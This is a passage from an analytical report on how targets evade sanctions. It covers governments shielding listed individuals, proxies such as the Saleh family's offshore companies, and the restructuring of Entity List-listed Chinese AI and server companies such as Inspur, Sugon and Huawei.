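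The aim also affects whether to warn a target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that threats of sanctions change behaviour more often than sanctions themselves. Ali Abdullah Saleh reportedly gave up Yemen's presidency in 2012 partly because of such a threat, before UN investigators began tracing his family's assets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also find that sanctions do most damage when the target doesn't expect them, because it has no time to stockpile. A government can't easily both threaten a target and surprise it. BIS lists companies without notice, which suits an attempt to constrain them but gives up much of the chance to change their behaviour with a threat first.

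## How governments shield people on the UN list

Although UN listings bind every member state, some governments protect the people listed. A target may have a **political connection**, a tie to a government or official with power over how others apply, enforce or lift a restriction. A good connection can spare the target much of a listing's effect without the target having to hide. Governments have given listed men public office and diplomatic passports, received them as guests, ignored letters from UN investigators and blocked the investigators' work. Governments have stronger reasons to protect a leading AI company, but they can't as easily supply the chips that a listing would deny it.

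### Office and passports

Musa Hilal leads an Arab tribe in Darfur, in western Sudan, and his militia fought for the government in the war there. Expatica reported that he has been on the UN list since 2006 over alleged atrocities. Two years after the listing, Sudan's president made him special adviser to a ministry. By April 2014 he was also a member of parliament, according to his entry in the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Sudan Updates Its Travel Ban and Assets Freeze* (2014).

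Sudan also gave Hilal a diplomatic passport in February 2011 and another in February 2013, four days after the first expired. Both appear in the copy of the list kept by SECO (2026), the Swiss economic affairs office. The renewal makes a clerical mistake unlikely. The travel ban applied whatever papers he carried, so the passport gave him no right to enter another country, but any border officer who saw it would know that a government backed him.

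His militia also had income that didn't depend on banks. The Panel of Experts on Sudan found in 2015 that the militia controlled the gold mines at Jebel Amir. The panel estimated that pro-government militias earned $54 million a year from Darfur's gold, according to Reuters' *Russia Blocks UN Report on Darfur Militia Mining* (2016). An asset freeze does little to stop income from a gold mine unless the host government acts at the mine.

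Hilal's protection didn't last. The United Nations (2017) amended his entry that October and marked both of his public posts as former. Sudanese forces arrested him the next month after he resisted a disarmament campaign.

### Guests of other governments

The UN listed Gabriel Jok Riak, a South Sudanese general, on 1 July 2015 for breaking ceasefires. On 2 May 2018 his government promoted him to head the armed forces, according to the United Nations' *Security Council South Sudan Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2018). He visited three countries in the next five months, and the UN Panel of Experts on South Sudan's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on South Sudan* (2018) treats the trips as violations of his travel ban:

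| Date in 2018 | Place | What he did there |
|---|---|---|
| Late June to early July | Beijing | Attended a China-Africa defence forum and gave a television interview |
| 26 August | Kampala | Went to a university alumni dinner |
| 2 to 6 October | Khartoum | Met Sudan's defence minister, watched a military drill and signed a border agreement |

He made the trips openly, and the panel's evidence came largely from news reports and the university's website. The Sentry (2018), an American group that investigates corruption linked to war, confirmed that he had no UN waiver for the visit to China. China almost certainly knew about the ban, because it has a permanent seat on the committee that listed him.

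A government that admits a listed general may not be trying to defeat the sanctions. The Khartoum trip is easier to defend than the alumni dinner, because neighbouring armies need to talk and the committee might well have approved the trip if someone had asked.

A listed person can also travel on another country's passport. In July 2019, a year after the UN listed him, Paul Malong, a former South Sudanese army chief who became a rebel leader, flew from Nairobi to Johannesburg on a Ugandan passport, according to a later panel report cited in UrduPoint's *Kenya, Uganda Fail To Enforce S. Sudan Sanctions*.

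A recent case in Kenya shows why dates and nationality matter. Abdel Rahim Dagalo and Algoney Dagalo are brothers of the leader of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Abdel Rahim is its deputy commander, and Algoney runs its procurement. Both visited Kenya between 24 February and 30 May 2026, according to an unpublished panel report described in Sudan Tribune's *Senior commanders in Sudan's RSF violated UN travel ban with Kenya visits* (2026). The panel wrote to Kenya to check and got no reply.

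The committee listed Abdel Rahim on 24 February, as Sudan Tribune (2026) reported. But it listed Algoney only on 28 April, according to The North Africa Post's *UN Security Council Sanctions RSF Procurement Chief and Three Foreign Nationals* (2026), so a visit in March would not have broken a travel ban. Algoney also holds a Kenyan passport, and a travel ban doesn't require a state to turn away its own nationals. The case against Kenya is much stronger for Abdel Rahim than for Algoney.

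### Letters without answers

Saadi Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan ruler whom rebels overthrew in 2011, has been under a UN travel ban since February of that year. His entry on the UN list includes a Libyan passport issued in Tripoli on 19 May 2021, when he was still in prison there. On the evening of 5 September he left the country on a Libyan government jet, which landed in Istanbul at 1:37 the next morning. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* on Libya (2022) records that the panel wrote to Libya and Türkiye two days later, and to Türkiye again in November with more details to identify him, but that neither government answered.

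A government risks little by not answering a panel, because the panel can't compel a reply. The panel can ask the sanctions committee to take the matter up, as the Sudan panel did over Kenya, but the committee acts by consensus, and any member friendly to that government can object.

Silence doesn't prove that a government is protecting someone, though. Some of the missing replies probably come from poor administration, or from officials who don't think UN paperwork is worth their time. The Libya committee had allowed three other members of the Gaddafi family to travel, on condition that states reported each visit. Oman and Switzerland reported the visits, but Egypt, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) didn't, even though the trips were allowed. Egypt did reply when the panel asked about another listed Libyan, who had reportedly died, and it enclosed his death certificate.

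### Stopping the investigators

Because sanctions committees decide by consensus, a target's allies can obstruct investigations as well as new listings. A committee member can place a hold on a proposal, which leaves it pending. In the Sudan committee, a hold can last six months, and up to three more if the committee agrees that circumstances are extraordinary, according to Security Council Report's *September 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016).

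Russia, which had friendly relations with Sudan's government, used holds effectively after the panel submitted its findings on Darfur's gold in December 2015. It first blocked publication, reportedly saying the report contained inaccuracies (Security Council Report's *May 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016)). Samantha Power, then the US ambassador to the UN, said a Council member was blocking the report "because its findings are so disturbing" (quoted in Africanews' *Security Council extends mandate for the panel monitoring Sudan's sanctions* (2016)).

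The Council renewed the panel's mandate in February 2016, but Russia then placed a hold on the five proposed experts, two of whom had worked on the disputed report. In August other members refused to extend the hold, and Russia rejected the experts outright. The panel's mid-term update was due that month, but there was no panel to write it. Security Council Report's *Sudan (Darfur)* (2016) dates the new panel's appointment to September. By the end of that month, the UN had also published the disputed report. The new experts had less than four months before their own final report was due. Russia had gained most of a year without casting a veto or having to defend Hilal by name.

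A similar dispute was under way in late 2026. The Sudan panel's final report was due on 13 July, according to the United Nations, and Britain called for its publication in October. allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026) cites a Sudanese official's claim that the UAE had pressed to keep the report secret because it has a section on Emirati support for the RSF. The official serves a government at war with the RSF, so the claim needs corroboration. The UAE also has no seat on the Council in 2026, so it would need a member to act for it.

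Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur*, reports that the United States wants to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to all of Sudan, but China and Russia want to keep the sanctions confined to Darfur. An ally can therefore protect a government or armed group by keeping sanctions narrow, even while voting to renew them.

Russia got rid of the North Korea panel altogether. A panel's mandate needs a Council resolution, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The panel stopped work on 30 April, after almost fifteen years. By then Russia was using North Korean missiles and shells in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating their transfer.

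The sanctions remained in force. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team, which published its first report in May 2025. Unlike the panel, it can publish without Russia's consent. But it has no UN mandate, and no Russian or Chinese expert signs its findings, so governments that dislike them can easily dismiss them as partisan. The end of the panel also makes the UN record harder to interpret. If UN documents mention fewer violations after April 2024, the most likely explanation is that fewer people at the UN are looking for them.

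### How often shielding works

Panels look for violations and report those they can support with evidence. They have no reason to describe a listed general who stayed at home because no country would admit him. So the cases above show that these forms of protection exist, but not how many targets benefit from them.

Panels also miss a lot. The 2018 report on South Sudan drew on only seven weeks of work because the panel started late. During those weeks the panel learned of a budget cut that limited its travel, and four of its five experts had trouble getting visas for South Sudan. Libya didn't renew its panel's visas when they expired in January 2022. Governments that obstruct a panel may look better in its reports than governments that cooperate.

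*The circumvention of sanctions*, from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, finds too little public data on corruption-related sanctions to judge how often people evade them. A few counts exist for UN and terrorism-related sanctions. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) counts unanswered letters. Two reports by the UN's Libya panel count offenders. The United Nations published one in 2024, and Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) summarises the other. U4 also cites a count of the countries and territories that apply terrorism-related financial sanctions effectively.

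| Subject | Count | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen panel's letters, up to August 2025 | 55 of 87 unanswered (63%) | Whether recipients refused or were slow |
| Libya asset freeze, 2024 report | 10 states and 16 financial institutions repeatedly broke it | How much money targets could use |
| Libya arms embargo, October 2024 to February 2026 | 5 states broke it | How many others the panel missed |
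| Terrorism-related financial sanctions, by May 2022 | 19 of 127 jurisdictions effective | Whether the rest lacked the will or the means |

The last row comes closest to a general rate, because assessors looked at both good and bad performers. It suggests that weak enforcement is normal, but not that most governments are protecting anyone. Even Britain, which strongly supports sanctions, punishes few breaches. Its financial sanctions office received 463 reports of suspected breaches in almost two years and imposed two fines, totalling £45,000. The campaign group Redress blamed a lack of resources, according to U4.

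The same caution applies to gaps in monitoring. The Yemen panel's experts started three and a half months late in 2025, but the UN's own staff had not proposed the candidates until February. The panel's arms expert started on 3 October, a month after the panel gave the committee its final report. Arms smugglers can benefit from such a delay even if nobody planned it.

These figures and the cases support the conclusion that the UN can do little when a government decides to protect someone. The Council didn't penalise China or Uganda for receiving Jok Riak, or Türkiye for admitting Gaddafi. The figures aren't enough to estimate how many UN targets have a government's protection.

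### What a government can do for a listed AI company

Sudan could do without Hilal once it had other militias. A leading AI developer is harder to replace, and its government may want it for economic growth, military technology and independence from foreign suppliers. Governments can protect even much less valuable businesses. U4 mentions Serhiy Kurchenko, a Ukrainian businessman whom Canada and the EU listed over the alleged embezzlement of up to $1 billion. He reportedly moved to Russia and got help there to build a profitable business.

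China supports its listed companies openly. It has no legal duty to enforce the US Entity List, so it doesn't need to ignore letters or pretend a trip never happened, as some governments have done for people on the UN list. In August 2019, three months after the United States listed Huawei, China's science ministry chose the company to lead a national platform for AI software and hardware. The appointment resembles Hilal's post at a ministry, except that it had a practical use for the whole industry.

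State investors also backed other companies after the US listed them. In March 2025, two months after Zhipu's listing, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into the company. SMIC, the chip manufacturer, agreed with Shenzhen's government on a $2.35 billion factory project in March 2021, three months after its listing. Chinese authorities were already spending heavily on chips and AI, so they might have made both investments anyway, but the US listings didn't deter them.

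China has also tried to deter companies from obeying foreign restrictions. A June 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out foreign sanctions China considers discriminatory. A bank or supplier with business in both China and the sanctioning country may then face a penalty whichever government it obeys. A UN member can't lawfully use such a law against a UN listing.

The United States has one tool against governments that don't cooperate that UN panels lack. BIS visits some foreign buyers to check how they use American goods, and in China it needs the government's cooperation to do so. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes purchases harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List.

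By December 2022 China had allowed enough checks for BIS to take more than twenty Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia kept blocking checks, and BIS moved nine Russian buyers to the Entity List. The penalty seems to work when a government wants its companies to keep buying American goods. It gives BIS little leverage over companies already on the Entity List, including the AI companies that China has most reason to protect.

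### Money without chips

Governments mostly helped people on the UN list by giving them permission, which took almost no money or effort. Sudan could print a passport, and Türkiye could let a plane land. China can't give a developer advanced chips in the same way, because the best ones come from Nvidia and TSMC, and the United States can punish those companies if they sell to a listed buyer.

Huawei is the best test so far of whether state backing can protect a company that is denied chips. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the next year, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, and Huawei was selling phones and AI processors with chips made by SMIC. Strong support from the Chinese government didn't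 prevent the damage, but it probably helped Huawei survive until domestic suppliers could replace some of what it had lost.

The shortage of chips has mattered more to AI developers than the shortage of money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls worked, but Liang, who did not, described the same problem.

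Over time, a government can respond to a listing by protecting its chip designers from foreign competition. Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres in 2025 to stop using foreign AI chips, so those data centres could no longer choose Nvidia over listed designers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Cambricon's revenue had already risen from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025. These designers still need factories that can make their chips in large numbers, which government orders alone can't provide quickly.

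Governments outside China may matter more in the short run, because a listed developer can look for compute in their data centres. Unlike Kenya and Uganda under a UN travel ban, they have no general duty to enforce an American list. But their data centres mostly depend on American chips, and the United States can refuse to supply more. A government that shelters a listed AI company therefore has much more to lose than Uganda had when it let Jok Riak in.

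## How listed people hold assets through relatives and companies

Listed people who can't rely on a government's protection can use a **proxy**, a person or company that acts or holds assets for them under its own name. UN asset freezes cover property held this way, but a bank that checks its customers against a list of names won't find a proxy unless someone has already linked it to the listed person.

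UN investigators traced the assets of Ali Abdullah Saleh's family in unusual detail. Saleh had ruled Yemen for almost 34 years when he stepped down in 2012 with immunity from prosecution, and he stayed in the country. In 2014 the Houthis, an armed movement from the north, took the capital, reportedly with his help. The UN listed him and two Houthi commanders on 7 November that year.

### The Saleh family's companies

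Saleh kept money in a trust, in which one party holds property for the benefit of another. The trustee was a Canadian company with the same address as a law firm. A related company, NWT Services, was on paper the only shareholder of three more companies: Albula in the Turks and Caicos Islands, Weisen in the British Virgin Islands and Foxford in the Bahamas. Anyone who looked up their shareholder would have found NWT Services, while the firms that managed the three companies kept the name of the **beneficial owner**, the person who ultimately owns or profits from a company, in their private files.

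The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen obtained many of those files. They show that on 23 October 2014, fifteen days before the listing, all the family's shares in Albula and Weisen passed to Khaled, one of Saleh's sons, who was not on the list. That month Saleh also moved $33,471,993 and €734,786 from trust accounts to Khaled's accounts at First Gulf Bank in South-East Asia. In December Khaled moved both sums to his accounts at the same bank in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and closed the old ones.

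The UN listed Saleh after the October transfer and before the December one, so only the December transfer could have broken the freeze on his money. It did so if Khaled was holding the money for his father.

The panel traced the link through fairly ordinary paperwork: a share register with the date of the transfer, certificates naming Khaled as director and owner, and the signature he had given a bank. All three companies used one mailing address in Geneva. A Geneva firm gave the instructions for running Albula until early 2015, when Khaled began giving them from an address in Abu Dhabi. Weisen's file included the diplomatic passport of another son, Ahmed, whom the Council listed in April 2015. The panel names Ahmed as Weisen's beneficiary in one passage and his father as its owner in another. If Weisen was Ahmed's, he gave it up almost six months before his own listing.

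Two banks froze about $4 million in the three companies' accounts. The larger sum was in the UAE. The panel met Emirati officials twice, presented its evidence to them and sent letters, but received no information about the transfers. The Bahamas said it would ask its capital but had sent nothing by the time the panel reported. Switzerland, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands answered all the panel's letters.

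By January 2016 the panel had traced $48.8 million belonging to Saleh and Ahmed. The total seems to include two Paris apartments at the full €9.65 million Ahmed paid, although he had borrowed €6 million of it. He owned them through a Dutch company, using the name Ahmed al-Ahmar. The name was a weak disguise, because his list entry, as reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2024), includes both that alias and the birth date in the company's records.

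### What two more years of tracing found

In its January 2018 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen put the family's assets at about $226 million, of which governments and banks had frozen about $35 million, or 16%. The increase came from better tracing. For example, the panel had found a second transfer to the UAE, of $58 million, from October 2014.

| Where | Amount | Status in the 2018 report |
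|---|---|---|
| UAE | $198 million | $166,000 frozen; the rest unconfirmed or not stated |
| Oman | $25.8 million | Frozen |
| France | $11.4 million | Unconfirmed (the two apartments) |
| Switzerland | $4.4 million | Frozen |
| A UK-registered bank | $3.7 million | Frozen, in an account elsewhere in Europe |
| Malaysia and Singapore | $1.2 million | Counted as frozen |

These figures are approximate, and the panel's rows don't add up exactly to its totals. The UAE may also have frozen more than it told the panel. But the difference between the UAE and Oman is too large for bookkeeping errors to explain. Ahmed had moved the Omani money out of Yemen in 2012, before the sanctions existed, but Oman still froze it. Moving money early evidently protected it much less where the government was willing to act.

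The Houthis killed Saleh in December 2017. His estate was then outside the freeze, unless the money went to Ahmed or someone acting for him. The panel thought Khaled would probably continue to control it on Ahmed's behalf. Khaled's credit card statement showed trips to Munich, Budapest, Prague, Vienna and Zurich, and purchases from two online shops that the panel suspected of selling equipment covered by the arms embargo. The travel ban didn't apply to Khaled because he wasn't listed. The committee never listed him. It removed his father and brother from the list on 30 July 2024 (UN Security Council, 2024).

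### Targets with nothing to trace

The panel also looked for assets belonging to the three listed Houthi leaders and found none. Several confidential sources said the three dealt mainly in cash and used other people to avoid the sanctions. This evidence is weak because the panel couldn't enter Yemen, but it fits how the movement raised money. The Houthis took a fifth of the profits of merchants and farmers, collected "compulsory donations" and made money from fuel that sold for four to six times its normal price. Almost all of this happened in territory they controlled, where no foreign bank could block it.

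Saleh was easier to investigate than the Houthis because he relied on banks, trustees and company managers to handle his wealth, and they kept records. The panel's reports therefore don't show that he evaded the sanctions more than the Houthis did.

Cash has limits too, because anyone buying goods abroad has to get money across a border. The United States later targeted the currency dealers who did this for the Houthis. One of the firms it sanctioned in 2023, Nabco, was the successor to a money exchange already under US sanctions, according to USIP's *Houthi Explainer*.

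### When a relative counts as a proxy

The Yemen resolution requires states to freeze whatever a target owns or controls, directly or indirectly. They must also freeze the property of anyone acting on the target's behalf or at the target's direction, and of companies that any of these people own or control, even if the proxy is not on the list. Some governments add a fixed ownership threshold for companies, which is simpler to apply but does not cover a company whose shares are all owned by the target's son.

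Someone has to show that the relative holds or moves property for the target, not just that the two are related. A real gift made before the listing would be a good defence. If Saleh gave Khaled the money permanently and kept no say over it, it was no longer Saleh's when he was listed in November.

The panel concluded that Khaled was acting for his father, his brother or both. Its evidence of the transfers is very strong, but its evidence that Saleh kept control is less direct. The documents it describes record who owned what and when, but include no order from father to son. The panel inferred the purpose of the transfers mostly from their date and the source of the money. The inference seems sound, because it would be surprising if a man who expected sanctions gave away two companies and over $30 million by coincidence. Still, a bank would be taking a legal risk if it froze a customer's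 account on that basis alone.

The legal rule therefore covers much more than banks can enforce by themselves. A bank in Singapore or Dubai could not apply it to Khaled without the panel's documents or an instruction from its own government.

### A shipping company that disappeared on paper

Ocean Maritime Management ran merchant ships for North Korea's transport ministry. In July 2013 one of its ships, the *Chong Chon Gang*, tried to pass through the Panama Canal while carrying Cuban weapons to North Korea. VOA reported that the cargo included fighter jets hidden under sugar. The UN listed the company on 28 July 2014.

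The company controlled fourteen active ships at the time. By 10 December, thirteen of them had new owners and managers on paper, according to the North Korea panel's report (UN Security Council, 2015). Each of the thirteen went to a separate company that owned no other ship in the fleet, and two new firms managed eleven of them. The original company's name no longer appeared in the international shipping database.

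The incorporation dates in the report show that the managers had prepared part of this before the listing. All four new management firms were incorporated between 30 April and 30 June 2014, as were three of the thirteen new owners. The other ten owners were incorporated within about six weeks after the listing. Shipping firms often put each ship in its own company to limit their liability, and North Korea had been moving ships between companies since at least 1999, so the structure alone proves little. The timing and the simultaneous renaming make the panel's explanation, that the company was evading sanctions, much more convincing.

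The panel considered that the new companies were working for the old one and that states should freeze the ships. It knew of no state that had done so, although twelve of the fourteen had been in or near foreign ports since the listing and foreign inspectors had boarded six. Mexico was holding another ship, but for running aground and damaging a reef. The same ministry was still in control a year later, when gCaptain's *North Korean Shipping Firm Skirts UN Sanctions to Gain Port Access* reported that the new registrations were valuable because they gave the ships access to ports and insurance.

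A ship is easier to track than a company because it keeps the same International Maritime Organization (IMO) number for life. In 2016 the Council listed the ships themselves. A later version of that list, circulated by the Superintendency of Banks of Panama, gives three successive names for one ship, the *Ryong Gun Bong*, *Chol Ryong* and *Pukchong 33*, but only one IMO number. A port official can therefore identify the ship by its number, whatever its current name. Companies also have registration numbers, but a new company gets a new one, so a list of companies has no equally reliable identifier.

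The panel also found that the same few people ran a changing set of shell companies, often for years. *Risky Business* (2022), by the American research group C4ADS, describes how investigators can use this by searching ownership and directorship records for street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses that supposedly separate firms share. The method works best against people who are careless or in a hurry, because a proxy who hires a new director and rents a new office leaves fewer matches.

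### Mapping whole networks

Two studies from 2025 look beyond single cases, which can't show how common these arrangements are. *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, by Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, uses twelve years of UN panel reports, among other sources, to map the people, organisations, ships and aircraft involved in evading sanctions on North Korea. It then identifies those whose removal would have disrupted the network most and compares them with the names actually under sanctions.

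The network operated in nearly 140 countries, though China and Russia accounted for just over half of the activities detected between 2010 and 2022. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in transport and procurement, and nearly two-fifths of the best targets that earned money. Mallory and colleagues estimate that about 100 more listings may have been needed.

That number is probably too low for companies. A firm removed from a map of past activity stays removed, but Ocean Maritime Management replaced itself in a few months. Listing a hundred shell companies would do less than listing the people who can replace them. The map also includes only what the panels detected.

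The second study, Haberly's *From London to Dubai-Kong* (2025), covers US sanctions of every kind. Haberly took the US Treasury's list as of February 2025 and counted each organisation once for every country where it had an address, which gave 9,384 entries. Haberly added founding dates from company databases and leaked files, and used official press releases to add details of who used each organisation. The analysis focuses on the 3,211 entries located outside the home country of the target they served.

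Among organisations not yet under sanctions in a given year, Britain's share fell from 12% in 1980 to 0.6% in 2024. Dubai and Hong Kong became the new centres, especially for networks linked to Iran and Russia. Both are major financial centres with good banks, so the targets didn't have to settle for poor services. Networks that moved corrupt officials' money mostly stayed in Western centres, which suggests that targets relocate when the pressure on them makes it worthwhile. The data include only organisations that the United States eventually found and listed, so part of the shift may reflect where American officials were looking. But the Saleh money also went to the UAE.

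### Moving before the listing

Saleh had plenty of warning that he might be sanctioned. The Council created the Yemen sanctions regime in February 2014 without naming anyone. By early November the press was discussing likely names, including Ahmed's, and Saleh's party said that the American ambassador had sent him an ultimatum to leave the country or face sanctions, according to al-bab's *Yemen* (2014). The State Department denied that the ambassador had met party officials to deliver one. In October alone, about $92 million left companies and trusts linked to Saleh and ended up in accounts in the UAE.

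Cilizoglu and Estancona (2025), in *Hide and Seek*, found signs of similar behaviour across many countries. They compared monthly additions to the US Treasury's list from 2000 to 2020 with leaked records of offshore companies. When the United States listed more people and firms from a country, other people and firms recorded in that country made more new offshore transactions the following month in places with weak financial supervision. This increase appeared in all three sets of leaks they used, while an increase in well-supervised places appeared in only one.

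The study counts transactions, so it can't show how much money moved, and it can't separate people already on the list from compatriots who feared being next. A political crisis could also cause both the listings and the increase in offshore activity. But individual cases support the explanation that people moved assets because they feared being listed. The US sanctioned Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, in 2018. In the four years before that, after the first sanctions over Crimea, companies owned by his family exchanged billions of dollars with shell companies run by figureheads.

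Delays after a listing give targets more time to move assets. Britain added Saleh to its own list on 19 December 2014, six weeks after the UN decision, and Khaled moved the money to the UAE that month. The North Korea panel also complained of such delays. Once a freeze is in force, it should stop such a transfer. The European Union's regulation on Yemen, for example, forbids any change in the ownership, possession or location of a target's funds that would let someone use them.

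Transfers made before a listing are harder to undo. In many countries, a bankruptcy court can cancel gifts that a debtor made shortly before going bankrupt. A UN freeze has no such rule, so investigators have to prove that the target still controls the property, as the panel tried to do with Khaled. The Council can reduce this problem by naming people in the resolution that creates the sanctions, as it did with the Gaddafi family in 2011. An AI company whose competitors are already on the Entity List has more warning, so it can order chips and set up affiliates before BIS adds it.

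## How listed AI companies reorganise, use affiliates or move abroad

Saleh could give his money to his son, but his birth date would still identify him. A company's owners, however, can rename it, sell it, split it or register it in another country while its staff go on doing the same work. This kind of **restructuring** can defeat an Entity List entry because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists legal entities, and a subsidiary or a firm founded by former employees is a separate legal entity even if it works from the same building. A September 2025 rule would have extended listings to companies at least half owned by a listed party, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

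Some companies also have months to prepare. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the committee of US agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the Trump administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. In November, members of Congress were still criticising the refusal to list dozens of Chinese companies, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*.

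### Inspur's American subsidiary

Inspur is a large Chinese maker of servers, the computers that hold AI chips in a data centre. BIS listed its parent company, Inspur Group, on 2 March 2023 but didn't name the subsidiaries. Chip suppliers were unsure whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. BIS later described the subsidiaries as free to acquire technology that Inspur Group could not, according to the law firm Fredrikson.

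Inspur had a subsidiary that sold servers from California. According to Asia Times, an Inspur company report in August 2023 called it Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems, and by April 2024 the annual report no longer mentioned the American business. Aivres kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026).

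BIS acted against Inspur again in March 2025, listing six subsidiaries, five in mainland China and Hong Kong and one in Taiwan, for contributing to supercomputers for military use. The main subsidiary's entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) has eight aliases and nineteen addresses. Three of the addresses are number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road in the same city. They are almost certainly the same place, because Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave". Despite this detail, the rule did not list Aivres.

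Aivres's absence from the list may not have been an oversight, because the export-control statute provides for a list of foreign persons and Aivres is a Californian company. It can buy Nvidia's chips without anything crossing a border. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Asia Times reports that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, while IANS writes that they went on to China. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that some of them went to China, but its report doesn't establish how many.

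US law forbids any company to buy restricted products on behalf of a listed one. The legal question is therefore whether Aivres was acting for Inspur or for itself, much like the question of whether Saleh's son Khaled was acting for his father. The shared staff and offices suggest that Aivres was acting for Inspur. Ownership is less clear. The Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake at 33%, and some Chinese commentators say, without citing any official announcement, that a state-owned company not on the list now controls Aivres. Federal officials have begun an inquiry, but its status isn't public.

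BIS did name affiliates from the start when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in November 2026. It added five of them, in three countries, along with a firm that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing was thorough but late, since an investigation had begun in 2024 and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, seventeen months before BIS acted.

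### Sugon's former managers

BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019 for supplying military users. A month later Sugon sold its 30% stake in Suma to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, a senior vice-president of Sugon when it went public in 2014. In December another Sugon vice-president, who had just left, founded the server maker Nettrix (Asia Times). Tom's Hardware, recounting a 2024 New York Times investigation, presents Nettrix as an example of how easily people can set up a new company and buy advanced chips before the United States bans that company.

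BIS listed Nettrix and Suma together on 25 March 2025, more than five years after Nettrix began. It accused them of helping to develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which are among the fastest in existence, and of providing significant manufacturing capacity to Sugon. BIS didn't rely on who had founded Nettrix, which was probably wise. People often leave companies to start competitors, and a listing gives them another reason to leave. If Sugon had simply lost its best managers to an independent rival, Sugon's own listing would have hurt it. The manufacturing link is much better evidence that Nettrix and Sugon were still working together.

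The five-year delay made the successor valuable, and a second successor may already exist. The Wire China reports that a firm called Changkuai has applied for ten patents, each listing the same three names that appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix. Changkuai's website also describes its servers in almost the same words as Nettrix's. One shared name would mean little in China, but three together are unlikely to be a coincidence, although they don't prove that Sugon controls Changkuai.

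### Huawei's sale of Honor

Huawei took the more drastic step of selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand. By 2020 American rules had cut Huawei off from most advanced chips, including those Honor's phones needed. On 17 November 2020 Huawei announced the sale of the whole business to a group of more than thirty dealers and other firms, with backing from Shenzhen's government. Huawei said it would keep no shares in Honor and have no role in running it. Within about two months Honor announced that suppliers including Qualcomm and Intel were working with it again.

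American officials disagreed about whether Huawei's sale of Honor had really changed anything. In August 2021 fourteen Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to list Honor, arguing that the sale was a way round the controls. The Washington Post reported the next month that Pentagon and Energy Department staff had favoured a listing, while Commerce and State Department staff had opposed it. A listing needed a majority, so Honor stayed off the list.

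Later events suggest that Huawei's sale of Honor was real. Yicai Global's *Honor Waits for Right Time to Launch Sub-Brand* (2026) shows Honor planning its products partly in response to a new Huawei brand, as a competitor would. Huawei also lost revenue by selling Honor. But Honor's new owners included a Chinese city government, so anyone who objected to Huawei mainly because of its ties to the Chinese state had reason to object to Honor too.

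A cloud business or a chip-design team might be harder to separate than a phone maker like Honor, because engineers in both halves would probably share software, patents and unfinished designs for some time after a sale.

### Manus in Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research on a user's behalf. The company behind it made the best-documented attempt by a Chinese AI company to change countries, but it was never on the Entity List, so its move isn't evidence of how a target escapes a listing. The company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

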